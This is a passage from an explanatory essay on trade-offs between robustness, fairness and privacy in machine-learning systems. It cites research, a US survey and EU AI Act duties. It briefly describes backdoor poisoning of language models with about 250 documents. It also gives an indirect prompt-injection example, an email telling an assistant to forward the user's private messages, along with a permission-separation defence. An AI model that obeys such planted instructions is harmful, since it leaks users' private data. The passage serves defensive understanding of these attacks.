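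For Cylance, an antivirus program, a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. Anyone could install the program, so attackers could learn which text it treated as a sign of harmless software and add that text to malware. Restricting who could use the product would have defeated its purpose. More generally, Raff and colleagues say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should plan for robust models. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close easier routes into their systems.

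Raff and colleagues' judgement that poisoning is unrealistic for most organisations now looks weaker, because Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Signing records does not solve this for a language model that learns from the public web, because the text may be poisoned before the developer collects it. Attackers also don't always need inside knowledge, though it helps a lot. Raff and colleagues cite a test under realistic conditions in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

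Language models that read emails and web pages face another attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text. For example, an email might instruct an assistant to forward its user's private messages. Vassilev and colleagues write that current defences do not stop every such attack, so designers may assume that some will succeed and try to limit the damage. They could give separate models different permissions, so that the model reading a stranger's email cannot send anything. This limit does not require the system to guess which users look suspicious.

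Knowing $p$, the share of inputs that attackers have altered, would do the most to settle the argument, but few companies know it. Musser and colleagues reported in 2023 that many cybersecurity teams lacked the expertise to detect attacks on AI, and that organisations had few trusted ways to share what they found. A company could estimate $p$ for its own system through random checks. Shared records of attacks would show which industries face the greatest risk, and whether attackers target some groups of users more than others.

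### Who should choose?

Better measurements can show how much security a company gains and who is harmed, but they can't determine how much harm is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations may need to accept trade-offs and decide which properties to prioritise for each system and use. They don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because they think it depends on the application.

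Letting each organisation choose how to balance security and fairness is useful, since a hospital and a photo library should not make the same choice. But it also lets a company decide about harms that fall on other people. When a bank tightens its fraud filter, for example, it receives most of the savings, while honest customers are wrongly refused.

For high-risk systems, Musser and colleagues ask organisations to consider which trade-offs would most benefit underrepresented groups, and whether using AI harms those groups in the first place. Many participants in their workshop wanted designers to disclose important decisions about trade-offs between security, performance, robustness and fairness. Disclosure would help people challenge harmful or discriminatory decisions.

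The workshop participants disagreed about how far disclosure should go, and many opposed publishing every vulnerability. A company can disclose a trade-off between security and fairness without giving attackers instructions. It might report that a stricter filter reduced successful fraud by 30% and raised wrongful refusals from 1% to 1.5% in one group and from 1% to 4% in another. Customers would learn much more from this than from a general promise of fairness, and attackers would not learn the filter's features or cut-offs. But the workshop report says that its authors knew of no established process for weighing these trade-offs, so a company would still need a way to decide them.

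A company could also ask the people affected. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions. They randomly assigned each participant to a scenario about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Participants rated decisions by humans and by automated systems, then chose between levels of two competing harms and explained their choices.

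One question about hiring offered a range of systems, from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour brunettes but gave highly incorrect results. Other questions covered trade-offs between fairness and privacy, and between protection from manipulation by an attacker and each of fairness, accuracy and privacy.

Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios. Their choices between harms depended heavily on context, including what was at stake and how sensitive the information was. Many also understood fairness to include more than the usual formulas measure, counting privacy risks and openness to manipulation as forms of unfairness. They regarded unfair or manipulated results as inaccurate. A company that reports only an equalised odds gap may therefore leave out much of what people mean by fairness.

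The study's design limits how far these answers can guide a real choice. After a pilot, Bosri and colleagues removed the neutral option, so participants who answered had to favour one side. The questions also presented each trade-off as fixed, although a real developer might have a better option, like filter C in the earlier example. Hair colour made the question easy to understand, but it lacks the history of discrimination attached to race or sex. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers did not know which of them had personally experienced such decisions.

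A more informative survey would show respondents measured results from several working systems and include people whom those systems had wrongly rejected. It could reveal whether people with more to lose choose differently. How much weight to give a small group that disagrees with the majority would still be a moral and political question.

The law can also limit the choice. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk uses. Bosri and colleagues note that these uses include screening job candidates and assessing criminal risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.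 Developers must therefore meet both duties, but the word "appropriate" leaves room for judgement about how much is enough for each.

Article 10 also covers the sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, that checking for bias may require. As adopted in 2024, it allows developers to use such data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict and document access, protect the data with strong security, and not pass it to anyone else. They must record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These safeguards reduce the risk of the data being stolen but can't remove it.

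Annex IV of the Act also requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe any trade-offs the developer made in meeting the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 10 and 15. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it, so this requirement falls short of the disclosure that many of the workshop's participants wanted.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In its original proposal of November 2025, the European Commission also sought to let developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data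 to detect bias, subject to safeguards.
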